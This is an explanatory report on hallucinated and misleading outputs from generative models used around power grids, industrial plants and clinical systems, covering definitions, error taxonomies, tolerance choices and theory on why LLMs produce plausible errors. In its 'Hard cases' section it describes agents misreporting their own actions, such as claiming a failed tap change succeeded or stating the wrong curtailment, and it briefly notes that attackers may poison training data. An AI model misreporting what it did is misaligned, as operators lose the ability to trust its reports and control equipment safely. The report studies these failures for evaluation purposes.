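# Hallucinated and misleading outputs of generative models in power grids, industrial plants and clinical systems

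## Where generative models enter grids, plants and hospitals

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and control a physical process, such as a power grid, a production line or an infusion pump. Generative models produce new text, numbers, code or images by sampling from a learned probability distribution. In the last few years, engineers and clinicians have begun to use them around cyber-physical systems, mostly as assistants. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), which produces text and underlies products like ChatGPT. An LLM can write false statements as fluently as true ones, an error usually called hallucination. The harm a wrong sentence or number can do depends a great deal on where it enters the system.

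### The control loop

A substation might supply a town at 11,000 volts. When demand rises in the evening, the voltage falls. A sensor on the line measures the voltage, but its readings are noisy and sometimes go missing, so a program turns them into a state estimate, the best available estimate of the true voltage. (On a large transmission network, the program fits thousands of readings to a mathematical model of the whole grid.) The controller compares the estimate with the setpoint, or target value, of 11,000 volts. If the gap stays outside a permitted band for a minute or so, the controller signals the actuator, a motorised switch on the transformer called a tap changer, which raises the voltage by a percent or two. The sensor then measures the new voltage and the cycle repeats.

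None of this needs a generative model, and the basic scheme is many decades old. But people still configure and supervise the loop. Before the controller is switched on, an engineer chooses the width of the band and the delay. Once it is running, an operator watches the alarms and can change the setpoint or order a tap change by hand. A model's output could influence any of these tasks.

### The layers of an industrial system

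Industrial engineers usually describe the equipment around such loops with the Purdue model, a stack of levels that runs from the machinery at the bottom to the company's office network at the top. Levels 0 to 3 are broadly the operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Readings travel up the stack and commands travel down. In joint guidance on AI in OT, the American and Australian cyber agencies, CISA and ASD’s ACSC, place examples of AI on each level:

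| Level | What is there | Example AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as programmable logic controllers (PLCs) | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance load |
| 2 | Supervisory control for one process or line, with the operators' screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the archive of past readings | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators |
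| 4 and 5 | Business networks | LLMs and agents for workflow, analysis of exported plant data |

The AI on the lower levels is mostly predictive machine learning, which outputs a forecast or a category. LLMs are typically used at the top, often on data exported from the plant. The agencies list both established and potential uses, so the table doesn't show how common each use is. As the table does show, many LLM errors stay harmless because an error on the business network has to get past a person or an interface before it can move a valve. But an error there can still affect equipment, since a maintenance schedule drawn up in the office determines which pumps go another year without service.

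### How an LLM writes, and what an agent adds

An LLM generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A sampling step picks one, and the program appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers usually make the choice partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. The model can repeat a voltage reading that appears in the prompt, but if the prompt contains none, it may still produce a number, because a number tends to come next in that kind of sentence.

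An agent is software that lets a model's output trigger actions. Usually, the software gives an LLM a list of tools, such as a database, a simulator or a work-order system. When the model outputs a request in the agreed format, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and lets the model continue. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* works this way. One of its agents schedules power generation and another simulates hurricanes to find equipment that could fail. LLMs coordinate the work, while conventional solvers supply the numbers. Safety depends on the list of tools. Even an agent that can only read data can mislead somebody, and adding a tool that writes setpoints lets the same model move equipment.

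### Four roles, from the desk to the actuator

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of LLMs in control systems, sorts published methods into design-time, supervisory and LLM-dominant roles. Control rooms and hospitals need a fourth role, for models that only give people information.

Generative models are furthest from the equipment when they write code or settings for later use. EPRI (2026), the American electricity industry's research institute, showed an example in a March webinar. Its Raphson assistant runs grid studies, and one of its agents simulates short circuits, checks the coordination of protective relays (the devices that trip a breaker when a fault occurs) and updates their settings. The engineer approves the scope of work beforehand and reviews the results. A draft like this would normally go through simulation, a colleague's review and a test on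 site before it reached a live relay, which is more checking than any of the other roles gets. But a relay setting may sit unused for years, so an error that survives the checks can go unnoticed until a fault occurs.

Generative models also interpret data for grid operators. EPRI's aLLarMa application answers plain-English questions about grid alarms and explains the results, and the 2026 version also offers basic suggested actions. Kroposki (2025) illustrates the need for such tools in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* with a flood of 1,000 alarms an hour. An earlier prototype from his laboratory, eGridGPT, suggests actions and tests them on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, before an operator sees them. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, leave the decision to the human operator because the software is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions.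 So the main check is the judgement of one person, who has very little time in an emergency.

In the supervising role, the model's output sets the target or the operating mode and a conventional controller does the rest. Du and Chan write this down as a control law. Leaving out the terms for neighbouring subsystems, it is

u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(tₖ)) for tₖ ≤ t < tₖ₊₁

Here u is the command to the actuator, x is the measured state, κ is the ordinary controller, and θ is the set of parameters the LLM supplied when the system last called it, at time tₖ. In the substation, θ could be the 11,000-volt setpoint. The inner loop runs at millisecond rates, while the LLM refreshes θ every few seconds or minutes. θ stays fixed between calls, and if a call fails, the old value remains in force. Du and Chan want every such output to pass through a safety filter, a program that changes or blocks a proposed action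 so that the system stays within its limits.

A worked scenario in Kroposki's slides comes close to this role. An alarm tool alerts the operator that frequency is falling and prompts for a Y or N on whether to redispatch automatic generation control, the system that keeps adjusting power stations' output to match demand. The tool is still formally advisory, but the human check consists of a single keystroke.

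In the last type of use, the model issues commands directly. The clearest examples are in robotics, where a vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements. Nobody inspects each command before the motor receives it, so safety depends on an automatic limit, which can be a safety filter, the controller's own bounds, or an independent shutdown system. Du and Chan observe that text-only models rarely move hardware on their own, and LLMs are far too slow for inner control loops that need a response in under a millisecond. Neither EPRI nor Kroposki describes a generative model that commands live grid equipment without an operator.

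### Power grids: what is in service

Much of what grid companies call AI is not generative. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the Texas load, describes its tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). In August 2025 it was running two forecasting tools, one for the charge held in batteries and one for large flexible loads, both based mainly on decision trees and related statistical methods. It was also developing a tool to spot anomalies in market prices. The report lists LLMs only under potential uses, such as searching internal documents and recommending actions in an emergency. ISON's *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems* (2024) describes a similar split for grid operators internationally. Tools for building copilots that help staff with desk procedures already existed, while researchers were still scoping automated decision support.

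The best-documented trial of generative AI at a grid operator is in California. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* reported in July 2025 that CAISO, the state's main grid operator, would try Genie, a product of the software vendor OATI, in outage management, where staff review plans to take equipment out of service. An OATI representative told GovTech that Genie can compare a planned outage with past ones involving the same equipment and flag mismatches for operators. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*, OATI held listening sessions with more than 200 CAISO staff and set out to train the underlying models on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures.

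Genie's role here is to interpret, which is fairly cautious, and this account of it comes mostly from the vendor. "World's first" is OATI's phrase, and the trade-press claim that AI had entered the control room for the first time is hard to reconcile with Kroposki's remark that energy systems have used AI for decades. Energy Central's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* relayed a target of full rollout by the end of 2025 if the tool cut review times without sacrificing reliability. That conditional target is not evidence that Genie was deployed.

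The assistants from EPRI and the national laboratories are at an even earlier stage. EPRI describes its relay-protection work as current R&D experiments and its online alarm demonstration, which covers a single substation, as early-stage. It also claims that the design of aLLarMa, its own demonstration system, eliminates hallucinations because operational data stay separate from the LLM. Argonne has tested GridMind on standard grid models, not on a working grid. Brookhaven National Laboratory leads a newly funded three-year, $14.2 million effort to build a foundation model of the American grid, as ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model* reports.

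Some generative tools are used outside the control room. NLR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* describes one, not an LLM, that turns coarse weather data into high-resolution data for planning studies. Errors in that data would affect the grid, if at all, through the resulting plans.

Rules on cloud computing are one practical barrier to connecting a utility's control room to a commercial chatbot. Kroposki says that the critical-infrastructure rules of NERC, the North American grid reliability body, currently allow no cloud service, so his laboratory is aiming for models that run on the utility's premises or even on a laptop. ERCOT says only that definitions in the standards may need revision to accommodate cloud computing.

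It is hard, even for regulators, to tell how far utilities have gone beyond published projects. No state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations by August 2026, though Arizona had opened an inquiry, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). On 17 September New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI use twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service as growing uses, and says the review will cover whether the AI involved is machine learning or generative. The order also covers gas and water companies, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026). In October, Connecticut's attorney general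 asked for a similar review. He said his office knows that utilities there use AI but that the extent is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

The industry also lacks a shared method for deciding when such a tool is ready. In August EPRI (2026) launched an initiative with more than 25 founding members to develop one, including levels of autonomy and tiers of use. Until a shared method exists, each utility largely decides for itself how close to the equipment a model may come.

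### Industrial plants

There is less evidence about how plants use generative models. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that LLMs are typically used on the business levels, but they do not count installations. Automation vendors sell assistants that draft PLC code and answer maintenance questions. Their customer announcements show that someone bought or tried a product, but rarely show whether its output reaches a running line or who checks it first.

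Du and Chan cite research on a design-time method that generates control logic for industrial controllers and verifies it automatically. The International Society of Automation (2025) was still proposing "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control systems. The safest reading is that LLMs are used around plants as office and engineering tools, that some predictive models run inside plants, and that public evidence of an LLM supervising a production process in normal service is lacking.

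### Hospitals

In hospitals, by contrast, generative models are already part of routine work. The main product is the ambient scribe, which records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. Doctors also use LLMs to draft replies to patients' messages and to summarise records. These uses are all interpreting, in the terms used above. As a check, the clinician normally reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

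Automated insulin systems act on patients through a control loop, in which a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm computes a dose and a pump delivers it. The established systems use conventional control algorithms, not LLMs. Models that advise on diagnosis or dosing are mostly still in studies and trials, and letting one directly control a pump or ventilator remains a research idea.

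An AI scribe's error can cause physical harm only if people act on it. If a draft note records the wrong dose and the doctor signs it, the next clinician may take the note as fact and prescribe from it. A nurse then programs the pump to match the prescription, and the pump accurately delivers the drug at the wrong rate.

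## What counts as a hallucinated or misleading output

If a doctor says 5 mg and an AI scribe writes 50 mg, the note is plainly wrong. Other outputs are harder to classify. A summary of grid alarms can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the alarm that matters. It is unclear whether a load forecast that is off by 6% should be called a hallucination, as an invented symptom would be. Error rates depend heavily on which of these outputs researchers count.

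### The definition for language models

Argonne National Laboratory explains hallucination as output that looks right but isn't. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) similarly defines it as plausible but nonfactual content and adds that there is often no sign that the model made it up. This usage has little in common with the medical sense of the word, which is perceiving something when no stimulus is present.

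*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Researchers in machine translation first used the term for output unrelated to the source sentence. In research on summarization, it came to mean any passage that the source document didn't support, even if the passage was true. Once people began asking models questions without providing a document, it also came to mean fluent but false statements about the world.

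The work on summaries also produced the standard split between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, and extrinsic ones, which add something the input neither supports nor rules out. If a patient says she has had a cough for three days, a note that records three weeks contains an intrinsic hallucination. A note that adds a mild fever she didn't mention contains an extrinsic one, even if she does have a fever. Cossio instead describes extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with training data or reality, so the fever would not count if she turned out to have one. The older definition is safer for clinical notes, because the next clinician will assume that the patient reported the fever.

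A citation can also mislead when the source exists but doesn't support the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test that checks these two things separately. For example, a maintenance assistant could cite the correct page of a pump manual but give a torque value that isn't on it. A technician who recognises the page number may not check the value against the manual.

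Liu and colleagues try to fold all of these uses into one definition. Anyone who applies the word has to specify a reference world W (the source of truth), a view V (the part of W that the model can see) and a conflict policy P (which source wins when two disagree). A truth function T then labels each separate claim as true, false or unknown. An output y, produced in response to an input x, hallucinates if

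T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in y.

The conflict policy is easy to overlook, but in a control room it can determine how an output is labelled. Suppose the operator's screen shows a breaker as closed, but a crew standing next to it phones to say it is open. A summary that says the breaker is closed matches the screen but is wrong about the breaker. Two reviewers could reasonably label that summary differently unless somebody has decided in advance which source takes precedence.

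If the transcript never mentions a fever, the formula classes the fever as "unknown", and so not a hallucination. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their own summary example by treating the source as complete, which makes the note's claim that the patient reported a fever false. A practical definition needs to cover both the world and the model's input. Under such a definition, a hallucination is a confident, well-formed output that the facts or the input do not support. "Misleading output" is a broader term for any output that leads its user to a wrong belief, whether through falsehood, omission, stale data or a false explanation of how the model reached it.

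### A definition in physical units

Physical systems have an advantage over news articles in that we can measure how far off a claim was, because the voltage at a given place and time was a definite number. Bahi and Masrur (2026) build a definition on this in *GridAnchor*, which simulates a rural distribution network run by three AI agents in a chain. Every 15 minutes, a forecaster predicts the load and renewable output at each bus (a connection point on the network), an estimator gives the voltages, and a dispatcher sets the batteries and decides how much wind and solar output to curtail, or hold back. Only the dispatcher is a language model, a tiny one with 0.83 million parameters. The forecaster and the estimator are ordinary neural networks.

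Bahi and Masrur define a claim as a tuple

c = (a, k, ℓ, t, v),

in which agent a asserts the value v for a quantity of kind k at location ℓ and time step t, with no statement of uncertainty. If v* is the value that physically occurred, the claim is a cyber-physical hallucination when

|v − v*| > εₖ,

where εₖ is the tolerance for that kind of quantity. For voltage the tolerance is 0.01 per unit (p.u.), meaning 1% of the nominal voltage, or 200 volts on this 20,000-volt network. For power it is 10% of the device's rating, and for a battery's state of charge 5 percentage points. An estimator that gives 1.020 p.u. for a bus at 1.035 p.u. has therefore hallucinated, and one that gives 1.030 has not.

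A proposed action needs a different test, since it has no true value to miss. It counts as a hallucination under any of four conditions:

- It breaks a device limit by more than the tolerance, for instance by charging a battery well above its rated power.
- It leaves a voltage more than 0.002 p.u. outside the permitted band of 0.95 to 1.05 p.u., although an expert controller could have kept every voltage inside the band from the same starting state.
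- The message misstates the physical consequences of the action by more than the tolerance.
- The software cannot parse the message.

The reference to the expert controller is a sensible piece of fairness, because it excuses a dispatcher that had no good option.

Liu and colleagues would probably not accept the whole list. They reserve "hallucination" for a false picture of the world and class a bad choice based on accurate information as a planning error, such as when a dispatcher has all the voltages right but picks a poor battery setting. An unparsable message would not count as a hallucination either, because it asserts nothing that could be false. They also want to exclude models that register uncertainty but have learned in training to sound confident. That exclusion is hard to apply because a reader sees only the false claim, and their formula tests only for that.

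The wider definition is more useful for protecting equipment, because an overvoltage does the same damage whether a false belief or a bad plan caused it. The narrower one is better for finding out what to repair. Hallucination rates under Bahi and Masrur's definition are not directly comparable with those from question-answering benchmarks.

In a chain of agents, it also matters which agent made the first error. A propagated error is one that a model makes only because it received another model's wrong output. Bahi and Masrur test for this by rerunning the agent with the true values instead of the upstream outputs. If the error disappears, it was propagated; otherwise it is a root error. A root error and everything it causes downstream form a cascade, which reaches the plant if the equipment carries out a hallucinated action. When Bahi and Masrur ran the agents on 52 test days without planting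 any errors, 36.8% of the dispatcher's hallucinated messages were propagated from a bad forecast. That percentage is imprecise because it is based on a small sample, about seven messages out of 19.

This test is easy in a simulation, where the true values are available. A utility would have to reconstruct them afterwards from meters that may cover only part of the network. The simulated dispatcher also always picks the most probable token, so its reruns are repeatable. Commercial LLMs sample tokens at random, so an error can disappear on the second run by chance, and an investigator would need many reruns to conclude anything about it.

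### Eight types of error

Bahi and Masrur sort cyber-physical hallucinations into eight types, H1 to H8. The table gives a made-up example for seven of them.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H1, confabulated value | The value is typical of the quantity in general but unrelated to the present moment | A forecast gives a village its average daytime load at 3 a.m. |
| H2, unit or scale slip | The digits are right and the magnitude is wrong | A load of 400 kW appears as 400 MW |
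| H3, sign inversion | Battery power, or the voltage's deviation from nominal, has the wrong sign | A bus at 1.04 p.u. appears as 0.96, so the dispatcher raises a voltage that is already high |
| H4, stale data | Old values appear as current ones | At 6 p.m. the estimator sends the voltages from 5 p.m., or from 6 p.m. the day before |
| H5, entity swap | Two buses or zones exchange values | The voltage at bus 12 appears under bus 21, and the reverse |
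| H7, slow drift | Values for one zone creep away from the truth | Each load forecast for a zone is slightly further above the real load than the last |
| H8, unfaithful rationale | The stated effect contradicts the action | The dispatcher curtails 2 MW of wind and reports 5 MW |

H6 also corrupts individual claims. Bahi and Masrur inject it, like H1, H2 and H3, at 1, 5 or 20 buses or in one to three zones.

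Most of these errors have counterparts in hospitals. A model drafting a clinical note can write milligrams instead of micrograms, report another patient's potassium result, or calculate a dose from last year's body weight.

The taxonomy is a plan for generating test cases. Labelled hallucinations are rare in operating logs, so Bahi and Masrur needed a list of faults to inject. The list doesn't show which types are common in service. The dispatcher's own errors were much less varied, and nearly all of them, 18 messages, misstated the total curtailment (H8).

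A type also describes how a value went wrong, not how far. If two buses have almost the same voltage, swapping the voltages produces two claims within tolerance, so neither is a hallucination. This is clearest with drift, where only 26.9% of the drifted messages contained a claim outside the tolerance, even when the injected ramp was built to reach eight times the normal spread of errors. Most of the drifted messages are therefore not hallucinations by Bahi and Masrur's definition, although an engineer would certainly want to know about them.

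A general-purpose LLM can refer to a bus that doesn't exist, unlike the simulated agents, which only fill in values for a fixed list of buses and zones. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a taxonomy of hallucinations in computer code, has a category for code that parses correctly but installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. In a plant, this could be a controller program that refers to pump 7 at a site with six pumps. *HalluClear* (2026), which covers agents that operate software through its screens, has a similar category for buttons and fields that aren't there. Invented objects are perhaps less dangerous than they sound, because a compiler will usually reject an unknown name, though it won't catch a program that swaps two real pumps.

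### How the tolerance changes the count

Bahi and Masrur call their tolerances operational choices and report the rates when they halve and double them. They measured these rates on the 52 test days, again with no injected errors. The rates are shares of claims for the forecaster and shares of time steps for the dispatcher.

| Claim | Half tolerance | Nominal tolerance | Double tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
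| Forecaster, load at a bus | 3.315% | 0.463% | 0.016% |
| Forecaster, renewable output at a bus | 0.090% | 0.003% | 0.000% |
| Dispatcher, stated voltage after its action | 1.242% | 0.000% | 0.000% |
| Dispatcher, stated curtailment | 1.322% | 0.361% | 0.000% |

Every column covers the same forecaster on the same days. Tightening the tolerance from 10% of the rating to 5% raises the forecaster's rate of hallucinated load claims sevenfold, from 0.46% to 3.3%, while loosening it to 20% lowers the rate to about one claim in 6,000. At double tolerance, the dispatcher doesn't hallucinate at all. Someone could therefore cite the same experiment to call the system nearly perfect or unreliable, depending on the tolerance they chose.

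The rates are so sensitive to the tolerance because they count only rare, large errors. The forecaster's typical error on separate validation days was 1.5% of the rating, so even the strict tolerance is more than three times that. A small change in the tolerance therefore adds or removes a large share of the few errors counted.

The error rate depends almost as much on whether we count claims or messages. At the nominal tolerance, 0.46% of the load claims are wrong, but 17.3% of the forecaster's messages contain at least one wrong claim, because a single message covers nearly a hundred loads. If the errors were independent, that share would be about 36%, so they must cluster in the same messages.

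The forecaster is a conventional neural network, so its figures are not evidence about LLMs. They do show why a hallucination rate for any system means little unless the tolerance and unit are stated.

A tolerance only makes sense for quantities that vary continuously. Other claims are either true or false, such as that a breaker is open or that a patient is allergic to penicillin. For these, any mismatch with a trusted record is an error, so an evaluator only has to decide which record to trust.

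### Forecast errors, faults and attacks

Bahi and Masrur say that measurement noise and ordinary forecast error stay within the tolerance and so are not hallucinations. This means that only the size of an error determines whether it is a hallucination. If an unexpected storm halves a solar farm's output, the forecast misses by far more than 10% of the farm's rating and counts as a hallucination, although most people would call the miss bad luck because nothing in the forecaster's data pointed to a storm. This happens partly because claims in this scheme carry no uncertainty. A forecast of 2 to 5 MW would have been correct if the output came to 2.2 MW.

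A faulty sensor introduces an error before the model runs. If a stuck voltmeter reads 11,000 volts all evening and an assistant reports 11,000 volts, the report matches the input but is wrong about the grid, and retraining the assistant would not fix it. The rerun test for propagated errors also works here. The investigator gives the model the true reading and checks whether the error disappears. In practice, the investigator may not realise that the reading was bad. Hyder, Mahapatra and Shamim (2024), in *High-Fidelity Dataset Generation for Sensor Anomalies in Power Grids*, point out that many sensor anomalies get past current bad-data detectors, so an investigator could easily blame the model for an instrument fault.

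Human misconfiguration can be just as hard to distinguish from a model error by looking at the output alone. If an engineer enters a transformer's rating in kilovolt-amperes where the software expects megavolt-amperes, an assistant that calculates correctly from that number will produce the same result as if it had confused the units itself.

Model drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as the plant changes and the training data go out of date, for example after a new solar farm connects to the feeder. It can cause hallucinations, but the term describes a trend over thousands of outputs, not any single output. It also differs from H7, in which the reported values gradually move away from the true ones within a few time steps.

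In a false data injection attack, someone deliberately forges the measurements. Bahi and Masrur distinguish this from hallucination by origin. The attacker corrupts the data from outside, whereas the agent itself produces a hallucination, from inputs that may be good or bad. However, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Security in Large Language Models* that contaminated training data can cause hallucinations. An attacker may have contaminated that data, so a hallucination can also result from sabotage.

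### Hard cases

An operator asks an assistant what is happening at a substation. The assistant correctly describes four minor alarms but leaves out the alarm for an overheating transformer. Every claim in the answer is true, so it contains no hallucination under either Liu and colleagues' formula or Bahi and Masrur's.

Some researchers count omissions anyway. In *An Evaluation of Requirements Modeling for Cyber-Physical Systems via LLMs* (2024), two reviewers compared GPT-4's output with a reference answer and listed omitted entities and interactions among its hallucinations. Counting omissions works when a complete reference list exists, but it works badly for summaries, which have to leave things out, and it would make every short answer a hallucination. The four-alarm answer seems better described as misleading, and as a hallucination only if it claims to be complete, as with "there are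 no other alarms". The operator is in equal danger either way, so a test that counts only false claims will miss some of the worst failures.

**A model can take the right action but describe it falsely.** For example, the dispatcher curtails the right amount of wind and the voltages are fine, but it misreports the amount. Bahi and Masrur count this as a hallucinated action under their condition on misstated consequences, and the other taxonomies have equivalents. *Refusing the Impossible* includes runnable code with a comment that makes a false claim about it, and *HalluClear* includes contradictions between an agent's reasoning and its final action.

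They are right to count it, because people use the explanation to decide what to do next. An operator who believes 5 MW is in reserve when only 2 MW is may plan the next hour around power that isn't available. But Bahi and Masrur's check only compares the stated effect with the real one, so it cannot show whether the reason a model gives is the one that produced its choice. An assistant's explanation might attribute a setpoint change to rising demand when the change came from an old example in the prompt. If demand was in fact rising, no physical measurement would expose the false explanation.

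If the estimator reports 1.03 p.u. for a bus at exactly 1.00, the claim is a hallucination even when the dispatcher would have done the same thing either way. The definition for values depends on distance from the truth, not on consequences. *HalluClear* has a class called "No Fatal Hallucination", but it covers agents that behave correctly or reach a valid result by an unexpected route, and a false voltage report fits neither description. It is sensible to record the error and its effect separately, because the same error could matter a great deal on a windier day.

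The reverse case is more worrying. If a bus is at 1.054 p.u. and the estimator gives 1.046, the 0.008 error is within the tolerance, but the true voltage is over the limit while the reported voltage is under it. A fixed tolerance will always miss some errors like this. Tightening it near the limits would catch more of them but would also cause more false alarms.

An agent may send a malformed request to raise a transformer tap, which the software never runs, and then report that the tap has moved and the voltage is back to normal. Liu and colleagues' definition covers this case well because the reference world can include the history of what the agent actually did. They cite an earlier benchmark, MIRAGE-Bench, which counts it as a hallucination when an agent acts as if a failed step had succeeded.

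Bahi and Masrur's scheme handles it less well. Its claims cover things such as loads, voltages and battery states, but not whether a command was sent. If demand falls and the voltage recovers by itself, the voltage claim is true and the false report about the tap goes unnoticed. Designers could fix this by adding command status as another kind of claim, with no tolerance, and checking it against the tap changer's own position signal. The agent's transcript couldn't serve as the reference because it contains the false report. If the position signal was wrong, the agent faithfully relayed a bad input, and the equipment needs repair.

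## Why generative models produce plausible errors

An LLM can report a power transformer tap change that never happened because pretraining compares its sentences with other text, not with the state of the equipment. Many later errors follow from this, and under certain assumptions researchers can calculate a minimum error rate.

### What training rewards

Most of an LLM's training is pretraining, in which a program works through a huge collection of text. At each point in the text, the program checks which token really came next and charges a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave that token. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the penalty smaller. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss,

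L(p̂) = E[−ln p̂(x)],

where x is a piece of text from the training distribution p, and p̂(x) is the probability the model gives it.

Suppose a manual in the training text says that a relief valve opens at 6 bar. During training, the model's penalty is 1.61 if it gave "6" a probability of 0.2, but only 0.22 if it gave 0.8. After thousands of manuals, the model has learned which pressures usually follow the words "the relief valve opens at". When an engineer asks about a valve that the training text never mentioned, the model still produces a typical pressure for a relief valve, because typical answers kept the penalty low in training. The answer looks plausible because it fits relief valves in general, but it may be wrong for this one.

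Pretraining data also contains no examples labeled as false. The model has to infer what is false from what is missing from the data, which is easy for misspellings but very hard for an incorrect opening pressure for a particular valve.

### Why a lower temperature doesn't help

Developers control the randomness of sampling with a number called the temperature, T. If the model's raw score for token i is zᵢ, the probability of choosing that token is

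pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A low sampling temperature (T) helps only when the most probable answer is correct. For example, if a model at T = 1 gives 4 bar a probability of 45%, 5 bar 30% and 6 bar 25%, and the true value is 6 bar, it is right a quarter of the time. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 57%, 25% and 18%, so it is right less often. As T approaches zero, it outputs 4 bar nearly every time and is almost never right.

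Low temperatures make a system repeatable, which is useful in testing, but they also remove a warning sign, the disagreement between repeated answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Anyone who saw all three answers would suspect a guess. At zero temperature the model would normally have repeated a single wrong date, and a check for disagreement would have found none.

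### Closeness in text and closeness in physics

The strings "0.5" and "5.0" contain the same characters, and both look normal in a prescription or a settings file, but the second value is ten times the first.

Cross-entropy doesn't measure how far a wrong number is from the right one. Suppose, for simplicity, that each number is a single token and the right answer is 0.5. Two models each give 0.5 a probability of 90%, but the first puts the other 10% on 0.6 and the second puts it on 5.0. Both receive the same penalty, 0.105, although the average error is 0.01 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. For a conventional forecaster trained on squared error, the penalty for the second pattern would be about 2,000 times as large.

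LLMs learn a lot about magnitudes from context, since a thousandfold error usually produces a sentence that nobody writes. Context helps least when the correct and incorrect values are both common, as with a drug that comes in 0.5 mg and 5 mg tablets.

In their simulated network, Bahi and Masrur planted a scale error in a dispatcher's message. The error raised the highest voltage to 1.067 p.u. and left seven buses above the limit of 1.05. No measurement was faulty, and no agent reported an error.

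### Generating text and classifying it

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, connect hallucination with the much older machine learning problem of sorting examples into two classes. They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid, in which the task is to tell valid texts from errors. Half of the examples are valid texts from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly from the set of all plausible errors.

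Any language model can take this test. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes. The examiner labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise labels it an error. If err_iiv is the share of examples labelled wrongly, and err is the probability that the model generates an error when it writes freely, then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

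The proof needs only some bookkeeping about the two kinds of wrong label:

- Some errors get a probability above the line. Each of them has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so their share of all errors can't exceed the model's probability of generating one of them.
- Some valid texts get a probability below the line. Their share of the training distribution is within δ of the model's total probability for everything below the line. That total is made up of errors, which count towards err, and valid texts, which together add at most |V|/|E|.

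Each half of the test has a weight of one half, so the two shares add up to twice err_iiv, and the inequality follows. If the model mislabels 10% of the examples and the correction terms are small, at least about 20% of what it generates is wrong.

The term δ measures calibration at the threshold. If texts above the threshold make up 70% of the training distribution, they should also make up about 70% of what the model writes, and δ is the gap between the two shares. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ isn't zero, the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of those texts up or down. Pretraining therefore tends to push δ towards zero. A badly calibrated model can avoid errors, for instance by answering "I don't know" to everything, but then it is a poor model of the training text.

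The bound holds even when the training text contains no mistakes. It also doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time, so it isn't specific to today's LLMs.

### Facts that appear only once

A model that has seen enough arithmetic can add two new numbers because addition follows a pattern. Birthdays don't follow one, so a model can't infer a person's birthday from other people's.

For facts of this second kind, an earlier result in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) links the error rate to facts that the training data state exactly once. The 2025 paper extends it to models that respond to prompts and may say "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With probability of at least 99%,

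err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the number of plausible wrong answers to question c.

A model could memorise facts that appear only once in its training data, but the share of such facts helps estimate how many others it has never seen. Alan Turing devised this method of estimation. If many of the species in a naturalist's sample appear only once, she has probably missed many more. Similarly, if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

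The guaranteed minimum error rate is close to the singleton rate only when there is a lot of training data. With 364 wrong dates per person and a perfectly calibrated model, a 20% singleton rate gives a minimum error rate of 18% for 100 million training examples, but only 8% for one million. For 10,000 examples, the correction subtracted from the singleton rate is larger than the rate itself, so the formula gives no minimum above zero.

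### Facts about one plant

The setpoint of a particular refinery pump has usually never been on the public internet. If ten values are equally plausible and the model has no other information, any value it gives has a nine in ten chance of being wrong.

The theorem averages over questions distributed like the training data, so it doesn't strictly cover a technician's questions, which are distributed differently. This difference makes the problem worse, because close to 100% of private facts are missing from the training data, whatever the singleton rate of the public web.

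Facts about industrial plants are less arbitrary than birthdays because factories buy the same pumps and follow the same standards. A guess based on industry practice will therefore often be right. It fails on exceptions, such as a valve that somebody set unusually low because the pipe behind it is old. These are also the settings where a wrong value is most likely to do damage.

Invented software packages are a rough parallel to invented equipment tags. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted how often five models named packages that don't exist, using about 40,000 generations per model. Depending on the model, between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages named were invented. The lowest rate was almost the same as the lowest in Spracklen and colleagues' earlier count, 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo. None of the five is among the strongest models now available. But package names are public,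 so an assistant without the site's tag list has less information than these models had.

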